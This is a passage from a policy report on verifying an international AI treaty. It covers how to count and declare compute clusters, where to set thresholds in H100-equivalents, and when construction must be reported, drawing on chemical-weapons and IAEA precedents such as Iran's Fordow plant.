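The Abilene venture raises few problems for counting chips, because the partners own buildings and none of them trains models there. A joint venture between two AI developers would be harder to count. Suppose the threshold is 150,000 H100s, each developer has its own hall of 60,000 on the same campus, and they share a third hall of 120,000 equally.

| How the shared hall counts | First developer | Second developer | Joint venture | Covered? |
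|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a separate company | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | No |
| Half to each partner | 120,000 | 120,000 | – | No |
| In full to each partner | 180,000 | 180,000 | – | Yes |

The last method fits the purpose best, because either partner might get the whole shared hall for a month if the other agreed. It counts the same chips twice, which doesn't matter for a threshold but would inflate the national total, so the state should list the shared hall once and name both partners.

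The duty to report a cluster shouldn't pass to a customer who rents it. Suppose a cloud company owns 150,000 H100s, which exceeds the American threshold of 10^20 operations per second, and rents half of them to a developer for 90 days. The tenant's 75,000 chips are below the threshold by themselves. Yet at half their peak speed, they would perform about 2.9 × 10^26 operations in that time, nearly three times the proposal's threshold for reporting a training run.

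The tenant might also slip between reporting dates. The proposal in the Federal Register required notifications every quarter, and its timing clause asks companies to identify activities planned for the next six months. A developer that signed a contract on April 16 and finished on July 14 would have had no plans to report on April 15 and nothing left to plan on July 15. (The notice's introduction also mentions activities during the quarter just ended, which would catch the run after it was over.)

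Under a treaty, the cloud company would declare all 150,000 chips, no matter who was renting them at the time. It might also have to notify its government before giving any one customer more than a set amount of capacity. The tenant would report the training run. If it didn't, officials would still know where to look from the cloud company's notice.

### The state where the chips stand

The strongest reason to put the main duty on the state where the chips are located is that its officials can enter the building. They also issue building permits and can get electricity records from the local utility. Each building is in one country, so there is rarely any doubt about which state has to declare it, even if the cluster's landlord, chip owner and customer come from three different countries.

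Even this rule requires care in defining a state's territory. The British authority for chemical weapons also covers the Crown Dependencies and Overseas Territories, such as Jersey and Gibraltar. If a treaty mentioned only "the United Kingdom", a data center in Jersey might not be covered by any state's declaration. Military bases abroad raise a similar question. For these, the Chemical Weapons Convention distinguishes the "Host State", where a facility is located, from the state to which the facility belongs. The Convention generally refers to places under a state's "jurisdiction or control", which is broader than its territory.

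If the duty to report is purely territorial, a host country may be unable or unwilling to carry it out. A small country that has just attracted a foreign data center worth more than its annual budget may not want to question the owner closely. A country outside the treaty has no duty to report. As with a cluster that crosses a border, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of four countries could stay below a threshold of 100,000 in all of them.

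### The company's home state

Placing a second duty on the state where a company has its headquarters would address some of this. That state can demand records from the head office, whose staff know about all the company's sites, and can fine the company if it refuses. The state could give the treaty body a list of every large cluster that its companies own or rent abroad. In the four-country example, the list would show 240,000 chips, and officials could then ask whether a network connected the sites.

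Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent. It requires each state to destroy chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses", as well as those in places under its jurisdiction or control. Ownership can therefore create a duty wherever the property is, but the ownership clause doesn't extend to what a state's companies own.

The 2024 US proposal went further, because it covered companies organized under American law "including foreign branches". A branch is part of the company, so an American cloud company that opened a branch in Norway and put a cluster there would have had to report. The definition doesn't mention subsidiaries, which are separate companies, usually organized under the law of the country where they operate. If the cloud company had set up a Norwegian subsidiary to buy the same chips, it could have argued that the new owner was not an American company.

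The definition also misses some owners of clusters inside the United States. It covers companies organized under American law, US citizens, permanent residents and "any person (individual) located in the United States", but not a foreign company that directly owns a cluster in Texas. Such a company would probably have set up an American subsidiary to sign the lease, but a treaty shouldn't depend on that. The treaty's territorial duty should apply to every cluster in the country, whoever owns it, and its home-state duty should apply to every company that a domestic parent controls.

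A home-state duty faces good objections. Companies can move their headquarters on paper, and a joint venture may have parents in several countries. The host state's laws may forbid the company to send customer details abroad. Host governments may also see the duty as a way for the United States, where many of the largest cloud companies are based, to supervise computing in their territory. And if both states declare the same chips, officials who don't check for duplicates will count them twice.

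Most of these problems shrink if the two duties have different effects. The host's declaration would be the official record and would give inspectors the right to visit. The home state's list would serve only as a check. It would give each site's coordinates, approximate capacity and local company name, but nothing about customers. If it included a site the host had not declared, the treaty body would ask the host about it. Under the Convention, a member state that isn't satisfied with such an answer can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, although none has ever done so. For a host outside the treaty, the home state's list might be the only information the treaty body received.

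State-owned companies complicate both duties. If such a company runs a cluster at home, the government that declares the cluster also operates it, much as with a national laboratory. If the cluster is abroad, the home state would be reporting on its own business, so its list would be a poor check on the host's declaration. The company might also claim that the host's inspectors have no authority over a foreign state's property. Members could waive that claim in advance for any building with accelerators. They would also need a special rule for deciding which halls count as one cluster, because a government may own three cloud companies that compete with each other. Treating the state as their common parent would merge all their halls on a shared campus, but a ministry could divide one project among the companies if the treaty treated them as unrelated. The treaty could presume that they are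 one company unless the government shows that each decides for itself how to use its chips.

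## Where to set the threshold

Once a treaty has rules for counting chips and drawing cluster boundaries, it needs a threshold above which states must declare a facility. The American texts set it at 10^20 operations per second, and MIRI's draft sets it at 16 H100-equivalents. The first threshold covers a few dozen of the world's largest sites, while the second covers facilities as small as two racks at a university. Both will soon become outdated as chips get faster and developers learn to train equally good models with less computing.

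### Sites above 10^20 operations per second

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. The low end was about right for clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data center at the time, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, had about 100,000 H100s. At 16-bit precision, these could perform 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, 1 percent short of the cluster threshold. At 8-bit precision, Colossus 1 and one Google site in Nebraska exceeded it.

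Since then the record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months, and many others have passed the mark:

| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Known sites above it, September 11, 2024 | Known sites above it, June 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,500 (10^20 at 8 bits) | 2 | 33 |
| 101,000 (10^20 at 16 bits) | 0 | 24 |
| 250,000 | 0 | 9 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 5 |

In the June data, eight more sites were projected to pass 101,000 H100-equivalents by December 1, for a total of 32. At least one of them, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, seems to be late. It was due to have 990,000 by mid-November, but it is not on Epoch AI's recent list of the five largest sites, the smallest of which has 769,000. The current total is therefore probably about 30. The largest site, xAI's Colossus 2, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 29 times the American threshold at 8 bits.

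About nine companies own the 24 sites from June, so the Commerce Department's range of zero to 15 companies would still hold for this list. A treaty body would have more work than the number of companies suggests, because it has to visit sites.

These counts are minimums. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 percent. If the missing capacity were spread over sites in the same way as the listed capacity, about 50 sites would have exceeded 101,000 in June. The true number is probably lower, since the sites that researchers miss tend to be small.

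The estimates for single sites are also rough. Epoch AI usually works out a site's power from its cooling equipment, then infers how many chips that power could supply. It expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. About ten of the sites in the June data are within that factor of the 101,000 line. Epoch AI also groups buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them, so some of the 24 sites might be two or three smaller clusters under the American definitions.

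### Why MIRI chose 16

MIRI worked backward from the training runs it wants to prevent. Its draft permits runs below 10^22 operations, puts those between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision, and forbids anything larger. An unmonitored cluster should therefore be too small to reach 10^24 in a practical length of time. The time a run takes is

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization),

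where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which it calls realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

They reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, which matches MIRI's figures. With 16-bit arithmetic, both times would double. The newest hardware would take about as long. The limit allows at most one Rubin, which would need 1.8 years to reach 10^24 operations at 4 bits.

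The two-year figure is a deterrent, but a patient group could still run 16 chips for two years without declaring anything. MIRI describes this as somewhat impractical. It considers the limit sufficient only in combination with the draft's ban on research that would make training more efficient.

Cost was another consideration. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a few old game consoles would not exceed the limit. MIRI has also considered a limit of 8, which would double the time from two years to four, but it expects even 16 to be hard to enforce.

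A low limit is more of a burden in MIRI's draft than it would be in a treaty that required only a declaration, because the draft gathers covered chips into monitored facilities. A large data center can stay where it is, under private ownership, but the owner of 40 chips might have to move them into someone else's building and use them remotely. MIRI does not consider this especially onerous, since cloud customers already work that way, but it might be for a hospital that keeps its chips on site to protect patients' records.

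### How small a cluster outsiders can find

MIRI's commentary also judges how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. The table sets those judgments beside the time each cluster would need for two training runs, on the same assumptions as before:

| H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | MIRI's view of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
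| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably also fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Challenging |

How hard a treaty is to enforce therefore depends heavily on the size of the training run it aims to prevent. If training becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations, a cluster would need more than 3,000 H100s to get there within a year, and governments have a fair chance of finding one that large. If it becomes dangerous at 10^24, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish in under two weeks, and nobody knows how reliably governments could find it.

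Epoch AI's work gives some evidence for the upper rows. Its researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They acknowledge that they miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to identify even above that size, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

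An xAI cluster in Atlanta, one of the smallest on the list, shows what finding 10,000 chips can involve. It had 11,000 H100s and some older chips in a shared building, together equivalent to 11,470 H100s. According to a copy of the data that Globaia (2026) published in September, the evidence came from written records. A county development authority approved a $700 million investment in January 2024, and Business Insider reported the number of chips from the authority's documents in February 2025. Satellite images were little help because the building's cooling equipment also serves other tenants. A company that had not sought help from the county would have left less evidence. An intelligence service has other methods, and MIRI thinks one could probably find sites of this size.

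Officials may find a data center and still not know whether it exceeds a threshold. Epoch AI first estimated that Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, had 130,000 H100-equivalents. The September copy of Epoch's data gives 32,000, on the assumption that the site holds about 213,000 H20s, a slower chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The first estimate is well above the American threshold and the second is below it, whether officials measure performance at 8-bit or 16-bit precision. Only someone who has seen the chips or their invoices can choose between the two estimates.

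For small clusters, MIRI's draft treaty relies mainly on each government's domestic powers. Governments can require owners to report, obtain sales records from distributors, and interview the technicians who build data centers. The draft also asks them to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that nobody assembles a covered cluster from loose chips. It does not require them to register every chip, because MIRI expects few to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters.

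MIRI's size categories will become outdated because newer chips need less power and space for the same capacity. With Rubin chips, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s fills only 16 racks, and one equivalent to 1,000 fits in two. Clusters of a size rated "fairly easy" to find today may be rated "unclear" within a few years, even if inspectors get better at finding them.

### Declaring the largest sites first

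MIRI's draft requires states to declare and centralize all covered clusters on one schedule, but its commentary offers a staged alternative. States would start with every data center above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, then cover every one above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and then continue to smaller ones.

The first stage would be manageable. It would cover the around 30 sites known to Epoch AI plus those missing from its list, and intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. Inspectors could start with the known sites while governments searched sales records for the rest. MIRI compares this approach with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but exempted underground tests because they were hard to detect.

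MIRI concedes that stages give a state more time to hide chips. The owner of a site with 12,000 H100s would have 40 days' notice, and a few dozen trucks could carry away all 1,500 of the site's servers. The test ban did not have this problem, because nobody could turn an atmospheric test into an underground one after it had happened.

A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring owners of any size to leave their accelerators where they are from the first day, even though sites would be added to the list in stages. Each state would also report its national total of chips by model on that first day. If the chips at the sites declared later fell short of the total, inspectors would know how many to look for. Because the total would depend on sales records, inspectors could detect the removal of a known cluster more easily than smuggled chips.

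### The objection that 16 is too low

When MIRI presented its draft online, one reader argued that the limit of 16 H100s could safely be four times as high. The largest training runs took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Working at 16-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to complete one, far longer than any ban would last. The reader suggested a limit of 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to reach the frontier even if better methods cut the computing required to a tenth. Another reader added that a cluster of 16 couldn't hold a frontier model in its memory.

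MIRI's researchers replied that most of the disagreement came from assuming different limits on training runs. They want to prevent runs above 10^24 operations, while the reader had assumed a limit 500 times higher. They also said it was better to assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, because developers now train with it. By their calculation, 64 H100s would reach the 10^24 limit in six months.

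The reader's own test has since become harder to pass. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's models with fewer than 10^26 operations. At 8 bits, 64 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 50 years. With the tenfold improvement in methods that the reader allowed for, they could train an equivalent model in five years. The case for 64 therefore depends on how well a treaty could hold back research, because without restrictions a tenfold gain would come far sooner than in 50 years.

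### Faster chips and better algorithms

As chips get faster, more sites exceed a fixed threshold. The sites on Epoch AI's list had a combined 1.7 million H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 13.9 million two years later, according to Globaia's copy of the list. If the threshold is low, a single chip can eventually exceed it. One Rubin is within MIRI's limit, but a successor with 1.8 times its total processing performance would exceed the limit by itself and count as a covered cluster.

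Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they make dangerous work possible below the threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in just over four years at the slowest rate, and in less than 14 months at the fastest. Barnett concludes that a threshold must come down as methods improve, and that controlling AI through computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

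Anthropic's disclosure is the most direct evidence of this effect. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), along with data on how its models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations set new performance records, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 13,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. A developer could therefore have trained such a model on a quarter of the chips that the American threshold allows without a report, or an eighth if officials count at 16 bits.

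In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing capacity, because small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for dangerous models, if they weren't already. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on which models are dangerous. Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest may have used more. Nesov estimated that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match the first version of Claude Fable.

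The bad news seems justified for a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but this is less clear for a low threshold. Sixteen H100s would take 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and methods would have to improve a hundredfold to cut that to two years. That improvement would take about four years at Barnett's slow rate and about one at the fast rate, which is how long a treaty would have to bring research under control.

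### Four ways to keep the number current

Because of these two trends, officials would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of declared sites manageable, but lower it to keep covering clusters that could train a dangerous model. The Commerce Department seems to have had the first aim in mind, since its Federal Register notice suggested that updates to the technical conditions might limit how many more companies the rule affected. Anthropic now favors a lower threshold for models. It called 10^26 operations a starting point when it backed a California safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more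 credible.

Suppose a treaty had started in September 2024 with a threshold of 50,500 H100-equivalents, about half the size of the largest cluster. By late 2026, four updating rules would have led to very different numbers:

| Rule | Threshold in late 2026 | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 50,500 | About 40 known sites |
| Scheduled yearly cut, by a factor of 3 | 5,600 | Those, and many sites too small for Epoch AI's list |
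| Scheduled yearly cut, by a factor of 60 | 14 | Any two servers with eight H100s each |
| Half of the largest known cluster | 740,000 | At least five sites |
| Able to match a 10^26-operation model in 90 days | 13,000 | Most of the known sites, and an unknown number of others |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to obey, since a company can tell years ahead whether a planned building will exceed it. Faster chips make the threshold stricter every year, which partly offsets progress in algorithms but also lengthens the list of clusters covered. To limit the work this creates for inspectors, a treaty could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets one threshold for declaring a Schedule 3 site and a higher one for routine inspection. An AI treaty could keep its declaration threshold fixed and raise only the inspection threshold when inspectors ran short of time.

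Scheduled cuts to the threshold could keep pace with algorithmic progress if anyone knew how fast algorithms improve. Slow and fast estimates of that progress differ by a factor of 400 after two years, so any rate written into the treaty would almost certainly be wrong. Drafters could schedule a review instead, but what happens if members don't agree would matter more than the review's date. If the threshold stays the same until members agree to lower it, one state with a veto can keep it too high. If it falls by a factor of three each year unless members agree to keep it, a veto lets the cut go ahead, which is the more cautious outcome. States that profit from large clusters would resist automatic cuts, so that clause might be harder to get signed.

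Setting the threshold as a share of the largest known cluster keeps the list short without further negotiation. This is useful for statistics but poor for safety. In the example, the threshold rises fifteenfold in two years, during which the computing needed for a given capability may have fallen to a ninth or less. One company could also change the duties of all the others by building a larger cluster. In April 2026 the largest site was Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 690,000 H100-equivalents, so a threshold of half that size would have been 345,000. xAI has since expanded Colossus 2 from 560,000 to 1.475 million, which would have raised the threshold to about 740,000 and exempted every site between the old and new thresholds.

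### A test based on what a site could build

The last row of the table is a functional test, which classifies a site by what it could produce instead of how fast it is. The best-known example is in President Biden's Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It defines a "frontier AI data center" as one "capable of being used to develop, within a reasonable time frame," a model that approximately matches or surpasses the state of the art, either in performance or in the computing used to develop it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025, in the order on data center permits that set the 100-megawatt test.

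Biden's order used the term to choose projects for federal land. The Departments of Defense and Energy were each to look for at least three sites to lease to companies. Officials only had to recognize a suitable proposal, and companies had a strong incentive to explain why theirs qualified. Under a treaty, a company might have reasons to argue that its cluster doesn't qualify, and the definition would give its lawyers many grounds for doing so.

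The threshold can vary by a factor of 12 depending only on what counts as a "reasonable time frame". If a state-of-the-art model takes 10^26 operations, a site needs 39,000 H100s to train one in 30 days, 13,000 to do it in 90 days and 3,200 to do it in a year. If the model takes 5 × 10^26, each figure is five times higher. Laboratories usually keep the number of operations secret, and McCandlish says outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. Officials who applied the test with public estimates would therefore have set the threshold too high and missed sites that qualified.

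They would also have to decide which model is the state of the art. One measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before developers refine it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 does better than its o3 on this measure, but o3 scores higher, 149 to 137, on an index of capability tests that Anthropic uses. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Kaplan cites these figures, which Radar Digital reports, as a reason not to base limits on loss alone. They are as much of a problem for a definition that depends on matching the best model.

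A more basic problem is that the state of the art advances, so a site that can build only last year's best model falls outside the definition, even though that model may be no less dangerous than it was last year. A treaty could avoid this by naming a fixed level of capability, such as that of a particular model on a particular date, and asking a technical body to publish every year how many H100-equivalents someone would need to reach it in 90 days. Operators would then have a clear number to follow. Officials would have to use the functional test to set that number, and could raise or lower it without amending the treaty.

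### The case against computing thresholds

Some critics would rather not use computing as the trigger at all. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, told the Commerce Department that the department's thresholds might miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects (Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

Anthropic's disclosure supports the first point for models, since a limit of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models. It is weaker evidence against a threshold for clusters. A developer with 100,000 H100s can train a 10^25-operation model in little more than a day, but its cluster would be covered regardless of the size of the run. Anthropic uses several of the largest sites on Epoch AI's list. A cluster threshold would miss developers who own and rent only small clusters, and lowering it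 would cover more of them.

The burden on open-source projects also depends on the threshold. The Commerce Department expected its rule to take 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies affected. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, which is trivial for the owner of a cluster worth billions of dollars. Open-source developers who rented their chips would have had no cluster to report, though they would still have had to report a very large training run. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would place a heavier burden on open-source projects, because it would cover many of the small laboratories and startups that publish their models.

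The main alternative is to test what models can do. Radar Digital describes a proposal from Anthropic to test a model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and its role in developing new AI. The proposal also includes independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Such tests measure the danger more directly than a count of chips, but evaluators can only test models that already exist, at laboratories they know about.

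Once a model has been trained, it may be too late for a treaty that aims to prevent it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterward. The parameters of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no inspector could confirm that a state had deleted every copy. Training, however, occupies a building full of hardware for weeks or months. With even a rough threshold for clusters, inspectors would know to check that building before training is finished.

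## Clusters under construction, expansion and reconfiguration

Companies plan large data centers years before the sites have any computing capacity, and they keep changing the hardware after the sites open. A treaty therefore has to specify when a state must declare a cluster, as well as how large the cluster must be. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed seven American sites that companies were developing for OpenAI. Their planned power totaled more than 9 gigawatts, enough for about 20 million H100s, which is roughly the world's entire AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Only the Abilene campus had any chips running, so a treaty that covered only working clusters would have required the United States to declare just one of the seven sites.

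### From cleared land to a working cluster

The first building at Abilene is among the best documented. Epoch AI dated its progress from satellite images, permits and company statements:

| Event | Date | Time before the building was fully running | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | May 31, 2024 | 16 months | Bare ground |
| Grid connection | Substation from 2022, expanded in 2024 | About 9 months or more | Transformers and power lines |
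| Shell nearly finished, cooling in place | June 28, 2025 | 3 months | A roof and rows of fans |
| First racks of chips | June 2025 | 3 months | Nothing certain, but OpenAI announced the delivery |
| Network | Probably June to September 2025 | Less than 3 months | Nothing |
| Building fully running | September 26, 2025 | – | Neatly parked cars instead of construction trucks |

Permits can reveal a project even earlier. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power of each. The application for Abilene's first two buildings included blueprints. But as Epoch AI notes, many governments publish less, and permits show only what a company planned when it applied.

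The grid connection would be a poor trigger for a declaration. Abilene's first substation was two years old when land clearing began, and a second one, five times as large, was still unfinished when the first two buildings were already running.

A finished roof is a better sign of when a building will start operating. Epoch AI assumes that this happens 150 days after the roof is complete, and postpones the date if there is no sign of cooling or power by then. The actual time varies, and the fourth building at Abilene, which had a roof by late September 2025, probably did not run until May 2026.

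The last steps are the hardest to date from outside. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were operational. Five days later, after a statement by Oracle, it lowered the count to two in its *Changelog*, which halved the estimated capacity to 255,000 H100-equivalents. The other two buildings had looked complete since March. Companies also use "operational" differently, some to mean that the site is drawing power and others that the cluster is online. The start of the first training job can't be seen from outside.

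Companies can announce construction milestones months before reaching them. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center developer, reported that the steel structures of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from earlier that month that shows unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

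Epoch AI's estimates of the time from construction to operation range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Using an existing building can be much faster. xAI set up its first Colossus cluster in a former factory in Memphis, which it said took 122 days. A treaty that relied on inspectors noticing new construction could miss such a project until the chips were running.

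### Declaring next year's activity

The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex, published by the OPCW, requires a state to declare the Schedule 3 production it anticipates for the next calendar year at least 60 days before that year begins, by November 2. If a company plans more production after that, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. Within 90 days of the end of the year, the state must report what its sites made.

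The length of notice depends on when in the year a plant starts up. A state gives two months' notice if the plant starts up in early January and almost 14 months' notice if it starts up in late December. The deadline for the first building at Abilene would have been November 2, 2024, about 11 months before the building was fully running.

Under this calendar, a delay does not require a correction if the new date falls in the same year. The last six buildings at Abilene were all due in 2026, so the state would have declared them together by November 2, 2025. Epoch AI later moved its estimate for the last two from July to November 2026, which would not have required a correction.

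Annual reports of past activity would be much less useful. The Abilene campus ended 2025 with 255,000 H100-equivalents and had four times as many by November 2026, but the next report would not be due until the spring of 2027.

The five-day rule makes sense for a chemical plant that can switch products within a week. Operators plan the opening of a 100-megawatt hall much further ahead, but under the same rule an operator could leave a hall out of its annual declaration and then claim to have only just decided to use it. A treaty on computing should allow such short notice only for changes that can be made in days.

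The rules are stricter for Schedule 1 chemicals such as nerve agents. A state must declare a new facility at least 180 days before operations begin and give the same notice of planned changes. It must also agree on detailed inspection procedures with the OPCW before the facility starts up. An AI treaty could likewise require longer notice for larger sites.

### How nuclear inspectors came to ask for earlier notice

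For nuclear sites, the IAEA has tried both late and early notice. The rule is in Code 3.1 of the "subsidiary arrangements", a technical document that accompanies each state's safeguards agreement. The 1976 version required states to report a new facility "normally no later than 180 days" before it was due to first receive nuclear material. According to *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009), this gave the agency too little time to prepare its inspections.

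The IAEA's governing board changed the rule in 1992. Under the modified code, which appears in the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), the state provides information in stages:

- a preliminary design as soon as anyone decides to construct the facility or to authorize its construction
- a completed questionnaire, based on preliminary plans, at least 180 days before construction starts
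- a second questionnaire, based on the facility as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

Accelerators are the closest counterpart to nuclear material, because a data hall can't train anything until they arrive. The first racks reached Abilene in June 2025, so a rule like the old one would have required notice in about December 2024, and a rule like the new one would have required it before the land clearing in May 2024.

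The modified code also treats any facility under construction when a state joins as an existing facility, and the state has 60 days to complete the questionnaire. With a similar clause, an AI treaty would have covered all seven Stargate sites in April 2026, even if the first declarations were due in stages.

### Iran and the Fordow plant

Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, shortly after its secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was discovered. On March 29, 2007, it told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the modified code, which its parliament had not ratified, and would go back to the original version. The IAEA replied in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) that a state could not change these arrangements on its own. Acton adds that the Iranian parliament had not ratified the original version either.

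On September 21, 2009, Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near the city of Qom. Four days later, the United States, the United Kingdom and France publicly revealed the plant, as Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* recounts. Inspectors who visited in late October found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Much of the piping was in place, but no centrifuges had been installed. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011.

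Iranian officials claimed that notice was not yet due, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Their claim was plausible under the old wording, which would not have required Iran to report the plant before mid-2010 if the first nuclear material was to arrive in 2011. The modified code required notice when Iran decided to build, which Iran said was in the second half of 2007. Other governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006. Depending on which version applied, Iran therefore either declared the half-built plant early or concealed it for about two years or more. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) concluded that Iran had failed to meet its obligations even if its own dates were correct.

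The best argument for an early trigger is that if the duty to declare a site begins with the decision to build, an undeclared construction site is already evidence of a violation. If states have to declare a site only when it is nearly ready, inspectors who find one under construction have no evidence of a violation and can only wait.

The case also shows that an AI treaty should put the reporting deadline in its main text and leave only the forms to a technical document. In March 2009, before the public knew about Fordow, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) examined Iran's return to the old code. Iran's safeguards agreement itself requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the agency had accepted the old code's 180-day rule as meeting that requirement for some 22 years. The adviser therefore found it difficult to call Iran's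 use of the rule a breach of the agreement, although it was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements.

A "decision to construct" is also hard to date. Iran said that Fordow was one of several protected centers it had prepared for various organizations, and that it had assigned the site to its nuclear agency in 2007. Satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. A cloud company could similarly say that it had put up a building for ordinary servers and only later decided to fill it with accelerators. A treaty could avoid arguments about intentions by dating the decision from the first recorded event, such as a permit application, earthworks or an order for accelerators.

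No trigger can force a state to comply. The UN Security Council required Iran to apply the modified code in 2010 (UN Security Council, 2011), but Iran again stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors have received no early design information on the reactors Iran has publicly announced. The inspectors also do not know the precise location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants.

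### The American calendar

The 2024 US proposal used a shorter horizon. Every January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, companies would have notified the Bureau of Industry and Security of any large cluster planned for the next six months. The first notice of a cluster would therefore have come three to six months ahead. Under the Federal Register text, the company would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions and 14 days to correct an incomplete notice or answer.

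A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters, after which it could stop. These confirmations would be useful if a company shelved a project and later revived it. But the proposal did not cover continued possession of a cluster. After Abilene was complete, Oracle could have confirmed for seven quarters that it was planning no other cluster and then stopped reporting, while a million H100-equivalents kept running there.

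The next table applies all these rules to the first building at Abilene. The American date assumes that the installed chips passed the threshold after mid-July 2025.

| Trigger | Latest date for the first notice | Time before the building was fully running |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build (modified Code 3.1) | Before May 31, 2024 | More than 16 months |
| Anticipated activity (Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3) | November 2, 2024 | 11 months |
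| 180 days before the chips arrive (1976 Code 3.1) | About December 2024 | 9 months |
| 180 days before operations (Schedule 1) | March 30, 2025 | 6 months |
| Quarterly notice of plans (2024 US proposal) | April 15, 2025 | 5 months |
| Delivery of the first chips | June 2025 | 3 months |
| Late addition to the annual plan (Schedule 3) | September 21, 2025 | 5 days |
| Full operation | September 26, 2025 | None |

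The last two rules would apply too late. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, this building could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days, so a large training run could be over before inspectors arrived. Five or six months would be enough to arrange a visit to a known company in a cooperative country, but not to negotiate inspection procedures for a new kind of site or to find out whether a state was hiding a site.

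Early visits also let inspectors see parts of a site that builders later cover. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the foundations could show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. On the ground, inspectors could record the cable ducts between buildings before builders bury them.

### New chips in an old hall

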